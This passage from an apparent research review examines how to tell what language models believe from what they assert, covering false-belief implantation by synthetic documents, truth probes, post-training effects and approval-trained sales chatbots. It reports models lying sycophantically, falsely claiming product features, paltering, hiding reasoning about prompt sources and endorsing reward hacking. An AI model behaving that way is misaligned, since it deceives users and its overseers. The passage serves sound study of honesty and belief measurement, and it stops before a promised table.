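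Even deciding whether a model has asserted something can be difficult. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) applied an automated judge to MASK cases answered by Gemma-2-2B. Where the model had continued a draft, the judge flagged 13 answers as lies that the reference labels did not count as lies. The reference judge had found no commitment either way in 11 of them. In one, the user's draft claimed that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continued in the same vein. Whether that counts as lying or as helping someone write depends on how lying is defined, and the choice affects the score.

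There is also little evidence that MASK scores predict deception in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 vision-language models with how often they won as the impostor in a multi-step social deduction game, and found no significant relation. With so few models and such different tasks, the study could easily have missed a real connection.

### Asking what follows from the claim

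Researchers can calibrate an inference test on a model in which they have implanted a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Some were events too recent for its training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others contradicted events the data did cover, or were plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The hardest were egregiously false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

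They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting describes the false fact persuasively in the system prompt. A language model wrote 20 versions, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- Mechanistic editing changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute, for instance so that the best temperature for baking a cake goes from 350°F to 450°F. They used a method called AlphaEdit.
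- Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model to predict 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Three tests measured generality, meaning how far the fact spreads into other answers. For the cake fact, the model wrote code for a smart oven, which needs the temperature even though the prompt doesn't ask about it. In the second test, it answered a question about a consequence of the fact, such as the safety rules for heat in commercial kitchens. In the third, it made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities. One example is a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. A separate language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers dropped answers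 that it found ambiguous.

Prompted and SDF models used the false facts in all three tests, though SDF models did so less in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. The false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest. The scores for recent events need some caution, because the unmodified Llama already found many of those falsehoods more plausible than the surprising truth.

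A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the false fact as well as one trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on the indirect tests. A model can therefore learn to assert something without learning what follows from it, and direct questions alone would not reveal this. Post-training often uses conversations instead of documents. Invented conversations worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both sides, but less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice.

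### Arguing with the model

A model can pass inference tests by following an instruction to treat something as true, as the prompted models did. Slocum and colleagues therefore also measured robustness. They told each model that its training had included something false and to answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the false fact. They had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out the contradictions that the fact caused.

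The prompted models often gave up the false facts. The SDF models mostly kept theirs, except for some egregious ones, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept its implanted facts through up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one transcript, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

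The control was a model instructed to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its own reasoning. This is good evidence that the SDF models were doing something other than following an instruction to pretend. It doesn't rule out pretence in general, because a model that had learned to keep pretending when challenged would also pass.

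Inconsistent knowledge causes the opposite problem. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse-cube law in physics problems, but identified that law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The two answers suggest different beliefs. The false law may have replaced the true one only in some contexts, or the model may have kept the true law throughout and reported it only when asked to find errors.

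Challenges to a model's answers are especially hard to interpret when the model was trained on human approval. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer just because the user objects, and so fail a robustness test even if its internal estimate has not changed. A stubborn model would pass, although a reasonable model should change its mind when the counterarguments are good. The test is most informative when it challenges both true and false answers, because a model that yields equally in both cases is responding to the objection and not to the evidence.

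### What the implanted facts looked like inside

The third part of the framework checks whether a model represents implanted facts as it represents things it knows. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. Except for the egregious facts, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the original as false, with either prompting or SDF. The probe gave this result for the prompted models even though they often abandoned the fact when challenged. Either the prompt had temporarily changed the model's estimate of what was true, or the probe was detecting what the conversation treated as true.

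A stricter test looked for any direction that distinguishes implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, whichever method had implanted them, but with SDF they missed all the false recent events and three of the five false events from the period the training data covered.

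Plausibility therefore strongly affected how well SDF implanted a fact. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained close to 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures. The probes detected some of the less plausible facts, but this does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved them. One of the probes relied partly on features for how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

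A model can also pass the behavioural tests for an implanted view even if that view doesn't affect later training as expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task) as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably. Jose and Stastny expected the view to limit the spread of misbehaviour when they next rewarded the model for cheating on coding problems. Instead, its misbehaviour in unrelated situations rose further than in models that had never seen the documents, with scores per run of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Using a prompt during that training that described the cheating as acceptable did prevent the rise.

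Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model expressed without overriding an older association between cheating and bad conduct. Documents linking cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning, a connection the model did not already have, did steer its later behaviour as intended. The evidence comes from one model and one training environment, and the implanted view was a value judgment, so the result may not hold for beliefs about plain facts. Still, it suggests that a new belief can coexist with the old associations it was meant to replace.

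### Choices and probabilities

The fourth approach tests how a model handles uncertainty without asking it for a verdict. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compare a model's "stated answer" with its "revealed belief". For the stated answer, they ask the model, for example, to choose the probability that a fair die lands on face 2 from several options. For the revealed belief, they have it complete "The die lands on face" and read off the probability of each number as the next token. They ran both tests on 12 open models in more than 500 settings involving dice, coins and choices between labelled options.

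In the simplest cases, the stated answers were almost always right, while the completions favoured the first outcome, such as face 1 or option A. Llama-3-70B made no errors in its stated answers about two coin flips, but its completions were off by 20 percentage points on at least one outcome. With partial information, the completions were often more accurate. Given text in which a die had landed on an even face greater than 2, the same model's stated answer was always wrong, while its completions were off by at most 10 points.

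Mondal and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, which MASK does not, but only on their completions. The base models' completions were always at least as good as those of the instruction-tuned versions, and often better. Instruction tuning can combine supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. Mondal and colleagues took stated answers only from the tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning widened the gap between stated answers and completions.

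The term "revealed belief" also overstates what the method can show. People who write about dice don't pick the numbers at random, so a perfect predictor of text would not give each face a probability of one in six. A model could know the odds exactly and still expect writers to choose 1 more often. Its completions could therefore differ from its stated answers without any insincerity.

A more direct test compares a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows that is relevant to the decision, the decision should give no further information about who is ill.

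Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and orders a test for 50 of them. If 25 of those 50 have the disease and only 5 of the other 50 do, the 30% figure is right on average, but the model's choices separated patients at 50% risk from patients at 10% risk. The choices reflected information that the stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices in medical tasks contained such information, though the amount was small for the strongest models.

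A model that reports random numbers and acts at random would also pass this check, so Yamin and colleagues add a second requirement, that decisions shift systematically as the stated probability rises. The two tests together would still miss a uniform distortion. If a model halved every probability before stating it, each internal estimate would still correspond to one stated number, and higher estimates would still go with higher numbers. Yamin and colleagues mention that preference optimization might teach a model to state distorted probabilities, but their tests could not detect a consistent distortion of this kind.

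*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* works in the other direction and infers the belief from many answers at once. For each of 500 cases in three areas (kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles and predicting the results of social science experiments), Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from a model, including probabilities, bets and decisions with stated costs. They then looked for one number z per case, between 0 and 1, such that

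log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of z),

with α and β fixed for each type of question. This is the reporting rule from the Great Wall example without the user's cue, with β in the role of a, α in the role of d, and the log-odds of z in the role of t.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the outputs ranked the held-out ones correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best of them, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to act when the prompt called the action a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder think these models may still have a graded belief but convert it into answers inconsistently. If so, a test that required exact agreement would fail to detect it. None of the prompts involved a user who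 wanted a particular answer, so the results don't show whether the same z would determine the answers under that pressure.

### Rewarding the signs of belief

All these tests become less trustworthy if training rewards the behaviour they measure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this deliberately in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact in a marked section of the prompt, so that the model would learn to act on any fact it found there. On new facts, the share of simple questions in which the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. The original model often went along with such facts too, but almost always mentioned where they came from.

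Sutradhar and Roger then used GRPO to reward the model only when it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On some tests, the resulting model matched models that had received SDF on that one fact, but it still gave way more easily when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against one of their measures of belief makes those measures harder to trust. Ordinary preference training may create a milder version of this problem, since people tend to prefer answers that sound sincere and consistent.

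They therefore also used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, the count was as low as it was for true facts, both before and after the GRPO stage. This suggests that the model was not internally marking the claim as false. But this lens, like the logit lens, can miss an estimate that never appears as words.

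## Does ordinary post-training change how truth is represented?

Early comparisons of models before and after post-training looked only at their answers. One of these, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the 25% fall in TruthfulQA accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning contributed most to it. This stage came before preference training proper and taught three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and Llama-7B to imitate the answers people preferred in about 100,000 comparisons. Agreement with stereotyped statements also rose, from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly because of fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that data about helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user claims. That would be a change in the reporting rule, but answers alone can't confirm it.

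In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the internal representations of language models, mainly from two open families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each family, they compared the base model, the developer's Instruct model, and a version that other researchers had trained with supervised fine-tuning only. They tested the models on simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, or what a Spanish word means.

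### Where the model recalls a fact

To find out where in the computation a model uses a fact, Du and colleagues used causal tracing. It needs a pair of statements that differ only in their subject, one true and one false, and runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers save its activations at every layer and token.
2. The model reads "The city of Seattle is in France", which it should judge false.
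3. The model reads the Seattle sentence again, but at one layer and one token the researchers overwrite its activation with the one saved from the Paris sentence. The rest of the computation then runs as usual.

Each statement comes after four labelled examples and is followed by "This statement is:", which gets even a base model to answer in the required form. The two statements must split into the same number of tokens so that the activation for "Paris" replaces the one for "Seattle". After the third run, the researchers record log[ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ], and they repeat the procedure for every combination of layer and token. If replacing one activation changes the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that activation carried information the answer depends on.

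Averaging the results over many pairs (238 for the cities) gives a map of influential places. Three positions stood out in every model: the subject, the object and the last token. The maps of the Llama base model and its two later versions were almost identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The Mistral family gave similar figures except for a correlation of −0.08 for the fine-tuned model on negated Spanish translations. That model gave false statements an average probability of 78% of being true, so a replacement could change little.

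These correlations are less impressive than they look. Before comparing two maps, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal steps and set everything in the lower half to zero. Because the steps depend on each map's own range, the result would have been the same if post-training had halved the effect of every replacement. Individual cells also differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even where the overall correlation was above 0.98. Some of the agreement is also inevitable, because any model that reads the sentence has to get the city from the word that names it. The maps do show that post-training didn't reroute the recall of simple facts, but they can't show whether it changed the model's view of a particular fact.

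### Moving activations from one model to another

Du and colleagues then inserted saved activations from each model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always moved the post-trained model's verdict as expected, but activations from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable while developing new ones.

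As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers. The base model's earlier layers produce (2, 0) for a French city and (−2, 0) for any other city, and its later layers use only the first number. Post-training changes the earlier layers to produce (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2) instead, and changes the later layers to add the two numbers.

| Activations taken from | Read by the base model's later layers | Read by the post-trained model's later layers |
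|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |
| Post-trained model | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 |

The post-trained layers can still process the old format, because post-training started from layers that could and only added to them. The base model's layers were not trained on the new format, so they pick up a quarter of the usual signal. This is only one possible mechanism. Du and colleagues present the cross-model results as heat maps without a summary number, so it is hard to tell how often or how badly the reverse direction fails.

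### The truth direction before and after

Du and colleagues computed each truth direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, at layer 12 of the Llama models and layer 13 of the Mistral models. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was high between all three Llama versions. They also fitted probes on five sets of statements, tested them on a sixth, and checked whether a probe from the base model worked on the later models.

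They also steered the models by adding the truth direction to the activations in layers 8 to 12 of the Llama models, to turn "FALSE" into "TRUE", or subtracting it to do the reverse. To score the first case, let D be the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") over false statements. Steering can raise D to 1 at most, so the effect is the share of that distance it covers:

(D after − D before) / (1 − D before).

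If D starts at −0.9 and steering raises it to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the base model's own probe accuracy for comparison.

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct | Steering Instruct with its own direction | Steering Instruct with the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
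| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction worked as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction, both for reading and for steering. On statements about cities, it separated true from false better in the Instruct model than in the base model. The Mistral results were similar. In one Llama example, the Instruct model gave "TRUE" a probability of 1.00 for "The city of Paris is in France", but after steering with the base model's direction, it gave "FALSE" a probability of 1.00.

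How much the steering shows depends on how the direction was learned. In the main text, it is learned from prompts with four labelled examples, while in the appendix it is learned from bare statements. With the labelled prompts, the last token comes just before the verdict, so the activation there may already hold the word the model is about to produce. The direction could then mean little more than "say TRUE", and it would be no surprise that it flips the answer in every version. A direction learned from bare statements is better evidence about how truth is represented.

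### The contrast with refusal

High similarity would mean little if post-training preserved every direction, so Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, which developers deliberately train into models. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models.

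The refusal direction also transferred badly from the base model to the Instruct model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the model's own refusal direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the Instruct direction made the model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base direction made it refuse only 8%. The method can therefore detect when post-training has changed a direction, which makes the stability of the truth direction more meaningful.

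The contrast between truth and refusal is probably exaggerated. In the refusal experiments, the post-trained models received their official chat formats while the base models received a makeshift one, and the Llama directions came from different token positions. The truth experiments kept the text the same. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a short instruction can turn even a truth direction almost perpendicular to its original at some layers, so the change of format could account for some of the difference in refusal. The refusal results also include an exception, a small Qwen model with half a billion weights. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the post-trained model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing its own direction did (4%).

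### What undisputed statements leave out

Du and colleagues deliberately used short, unambiguous statements. Truth and common opinion agree on such statements, so the stable direction might represent either. No user in these prompts wants a particular answer, so u from the Great Wall example is always 0. A model whose estimate changes only when a user presses for agreement would therefore look the same as one whose estimate never changes.

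These averages, like AUROC, can also stay stable when the representation of single facts changes. Du and colleagues tested facts that had come up in training by extracting 100 true statements from the fine-tuning data and making a false counterpart for each. The locations matched for these facts too, with a correlation above 0.99 in both families. But the models were trained on true statements they probably already knew, which is a milder test than rewarding them for a falsehood.

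The checkpoints also don't isolate preference training. One team fine-tuned the base Llama on Tülu 3, a public collection of conversations, while Meta trained the Instruct model separately with its own data. Any difference between the two could therefore come from preference training or from the different fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned Mistral did no better than guessing in the probe experiments, so Du and colleagues excluded it from those experiments. Their results support only the conclusion that, in two model families with 7 to 8 billion weights, post-training as a whole barely changed the direction that separates plainly true from plainly false statements.

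### When the user states an opinion

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a case that those statements exclude. The researchers asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography in which the user claims expertise (for example, "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley") and states an answer. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted the new one as a sycophantic lie. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography, in which the model kept its original answer.

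They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, such as definitions, scientific facts and facts about fictional worlds, and tested whether the probes could also detect the sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The direction for ordinary truth and the direction for sycophantic lying were also more alike in the base models than in the chat models. The results were similar for a third Llama and the Qwen models they tested.

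This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, because the direction for ordinary facts can stay the same while answers given to please a user line up with it less well. In practice, a probe built from textbook facts is weakest on the lies that preference training is most likely to encourage. The probe's score was already poor in the base models, at 0.74, and post-training lowered it further.

It is harder to say whether the model's estimate changed. In the 70-billion-weight chat model, a probe trained on the sycophantic cases had an AUROC above 0.95, and so did probes trained on each kind of ordinary truth. A single probe trained on all of these cases also did well on each kind. So a probe can still distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones using the chat model's activations. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents its own sycophancy, and that post-training has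 moved that representation away from other kinds of untruth. But a probe trained on labelled lies will use any difference between them and honest answers, which need not be the model's judgment that the answer is false. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Do internal directions reorganise?

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) set out to compare instruction-tuned models with versions that had also received preference training. They used four model families, with 7 to 8 billion weights per model, and 20,439 prompts labelled by the values they involve and by whether they are safe. They report that preference training reorganises the models' internal directions, and they call this "belief change".

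Their "belief" is a direction that makes a particular next word more likely. They apply the logit lens to layer ℓ and ask which small change to the activation h would most increase the probability of y, the first token of the benchmark's reference answer. Working out the derivative gives

v_ℓ = w_y − Σ_k p_ℓ(k) w_k,

where w_k is the row of the output matrix W_U for token k and p_ℓ(k) is the probability the lens gives that token. In words, take the row for the target word and subtract the average row, weighted by what the layer currently predicts. Nothing in this formula concerns whether a statement is true. If a reference answer opens with "I can't help with that", the "belief" is whatever makes the word "I" more likely.

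Saha and colleagues measure how much this direction turns from one layer to the next and call the total "torsion." For most of their results, however, they use a different measure, which compares a whole layer's activations with the next layer's and keeps only the part that behaves like a rotation. That measure doesn't involve the target word, so the main findings are not about belief, even in the paper's special sense.

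Concepts such as justice shifted more on average than those the benchmark classes as factual, although war, which it classes as factual, shifted the most. Safe prompts shifted more than unsafe ones, which suggests that preference training does more than teach a model to refuse. But the changes were tiny, with raw shifts of 0.002 to 0.008 from starting values of about 0.97 to 0.99, and Saha and colleagues say they found correlations, not causes. The location of the change is also uncertain in some cases. In Llama, the average peak was at layer 20 of 32, with a standard deviation of 13 layers across prompts.

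The appendix also lists the same model identifier for the instruction-tuned and preference-trained models in the Mistral pair, and does the same for the Llama pair. If the identifiers are correct, two of the four comparisons compare a model with itself. But when Saha and colleagues did this on purpose, they found shifts below 0.0001, whereas they report a shift of 0.0078 for Mistral on safe prompts. Either the appendix contains a mistake or the shifts come from something other than preference training. The OLMo 2 pair is safer evidence because its checkpoints are clearly different, one from before DPO and one from after.

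The two sets of results are compatible. Du and colleagues measured one direction, at one layer, that separates true statements from false ones. The torsion measure summarizes overall movement in a layer's activations, on prompts chosen for their values. A model could keep its truth direction exactly and still show more torsion, because its activations can change along thousands of other directions.

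### One stage at a time

Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, which lets outsiders see when a change occurs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied whether post-training changes what a model represents or how its answers use the representation. He used checkpoints of this kind from the OLMo and Apertus projects, along with base and finished versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, all with 4 to 12 billion weights.

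One of his tests uses 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers, so it mainly changed the reporting rule. Because the probes were refit after post-training, their scores don't show whether the information stayed in the same direction.

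To find where the repair happened, he built hybrid models from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, and also swapped activations between checkpoints at selected tokens. The hybrids suggested that the repair was in the weights of the middle layers. From about the middle of the network upward, swapping activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, the tokens of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. So the training changed the representation of the statement somewhat, at least in that model.

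Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scored how well each model's answers separated the two kinds of text using d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when the answers rank the texts the wrong way round. Probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers often did not, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average across the six families. For OLMo 2 on textbook summaries, d′ went from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the change came during fine-tuning, which had also contributed most to the fall in TruthfulQA accuracy in the 2024 work. The pattern was different for one version of OLMo 3 on short chat messages, where d′ was −0.09 after fine-tuning and fell to −0.30 only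 with DPO.

An experiment by Laubrock suggests that the training data sets the direction of such changes. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in one version, added 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. The labels improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing are different. Probe results on the texts themselves hardly changed. A small amount of training on a judgment can therefore redirect the answers while leaving the underlying information largely unchanged. However, the model can judge authorship from the text in front of it, whereas it has to recall facts from memory.

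*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for detecting whether a model is being tested across training stages. In OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training all had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other. The base model's direction had a similarity of only 0.72 with them in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. If truth directions behave the same way, comparing a base model with a finished one will mostly measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning, and very little of the difference will come from preference training. However, these models were trained on the developers' ordinary data, and a stage that had little effect here could still move the direction if its data rewarded agreeing with a user who is wrong.

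## Does training on user approval change a model's view of the facts?

The finished models in those comparisons had been through several kinds of training, on data chosen for many purposes. A cleaner test would reward a model only for satisfying its user and then check whether its grasp of the facts changed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained models this way as sales assistants in an imaginary online shop. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) then compared those models' claims with their apparent beliefs.

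### The shop

Every scenario offers three products of one kind, such as televisions or microwave ovens, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot sees a table of the features, while the customer sees only the prices and has to ask about everything else. The table may list a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified.

During training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and chose the better of two service interactions before finding out whether its purchase had the feature it wanted. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using DPO in some runs and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model, in others. The models already replied like polite assistants before this training, so the experiment probably started from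 chat models and measured the effect of further approval training.

As Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, customers' satisfaction ratings rose steadily while their real benefit fell below zero. The benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. In a test with 200 people, those who talked to an approval-trained Llama-3-8B rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the chat and 2.65 once they learned what they had bought. Their average benefit was −0.16. A version trained with a simulated customer who learned the outcome before giving feedback did much better on benefit and on the later rating.

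### What approval did to the claims

*Machine Bullshit* varied one fact in each of 1,200 test scenarios: whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The cheapest product would please the customer most if it had the feature, so a chatbot has the most to gain from claiming that it does. Each scenario had three versions, which listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. A separate language model judged whether each reply claimed the feature was there, claimed it was missing or left the matter open. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, as percentages of replies.

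| Feature in the table | Before: claimed present | Before: left open | Before: claimed absent | After: claimed present | After: left open | After: claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

In one scenario, the customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button, and the table did not specify whether the cheapest model had one. Before training, the chatbot said so. Afterwards, it claimed that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Its false positive claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

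Liang and colleagues summarize the link between fact and claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the claims have nothing to do with the facts and 1 when the facts determine them completely. For a table with three rows and three columns,

V = √( χ² / 2n ),

where n is the number of replies and χ² measures how far the counts depart from those one would expect if the rows made no difference. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They conclude that the model had become largely indifferent to the truth.

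The same table supports a milder description. Before training, the log-odds of claiming the feature were 1.95 when it was present and −2.01 when it was absent, a gap of 3.96. After training, they were 3.79 and 0.75, a gap of 3.05. About three quarters of the original gap remained, and the fraction is nearly the same for Llama-2-7B. The midpoint between the two values changed more, rising from about 0 to 2.3. In terms of the Great Wall example, the weight on the fact shrank somewhat, while the lean toward "yes" grew a great deal. The experiment cannot show whether the lean is a response to the customer's wish (c) or a constant habit (d), because the customer always wants the feature.

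V fell by more than half because nearly every answer is now "yes", which leaves little variation for the facts to explain. The distinction hardly matters to a customer, since a chatbot that says "yes" to 68% of absent features is useless either way, but it matters more for repairing the chatbot. The trained chatbot's answers still depend on what the table lists, so that information must still reach its output.

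Approval training also made the replies more misleading in ways that don't require false claims. A language model judge found that paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, became 57.8% more common in the shop, and unverified claims 55.6% more common. Paltering also became more harmful, with its estimated reduction in customers' benefit rising from 0.49 to 0.89 in a regression. The judge's labels are less reliable than the claim counts, because people asked to spot paltering and similar tricks in a separate set of replies barely agreed with one another. Paltering also doesn't help much in finding out what a model's estimates are, since a model can choose truths selectively only if the relevant facts still affect its computation.

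### Why satisfied raters reward false claims

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why this kind of feedback goes wrong. Let s be everything that happened, including what the assistant did, and let G(s) be its true value to the rater. The rater sees only a part, o(s), and fills in the rest with beliefs B(s′ | o), the probability that s′ is what really happened given what was visible. The theory assumes that raters choose noisily but tend to prefer whatever looks better to them. A system trained on their choices then learns to maximize

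G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

summed over all the possibilities s′. In words, it learns to maximize how good things look, averaged over what the rater thinks may have happened.

In the shop example, suppose that a product with the required feature is worth +1 to the customer, a product without it −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot claims that the feature is present, and the customer thinks such claims have an 80% chance of being true. The claim then gets a rating of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 whether or not it is true, while an honest "no" gets 0. If the feature is absent, the sale is really worth −1, so the customer overestimates it by 1.6. The false claim gets a higher rating than the honest answer whenever the customer's trust is above 50%, and a customer who gives feedback before seeing the product has learned nothing that would lower that trust.

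Lang and colleagues prove that such training goes wrong in at least one of two ways. Write J for the average true value of a system's behaviour, J_obs for how good it looks on average, E⁺ for the average overestimate and E⁻ for the average underestimate. By definition,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If no system both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is best. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. With a higher E⁺, the system makes itself look better than it is, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. With a lower E⁻, it gives up some of J to avoid looking worse than it is, which the paper calls overjustification. In one example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. Hiding error messages would be deceptive inflation, and producing long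 logs that the user doesn't want, to prove that everything worked, would be overjustification. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The paper extends the argument to DPO, which learns from the same choices.

The theory concerns behaviour and assumes that the system can see everything, so it doesn't predict whether the system's internal estimates will change. It shows that the reward for saying "yes" in the shop is the same whether the feature is present or absent, so the reward gives the model no incentive to erase the fact or to use it. If continued long enough, this kind of training should drive V to 0. In the real models, V stopped well short of 0, perhaps because training ended first or kept the models close to their starting point.

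### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang and colleagues turn this into a number by comparing a model's claims with its own beliefs instead of with the facts. For each statement, p is the model's belief that the statement is true, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

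BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √( q(1 − q) ),

where μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs and q is the share of "true" claims. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means that they are uncorrelated.

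Suppose a model has the following beliefs about six statements. The table compares four ways of turning them into claims.

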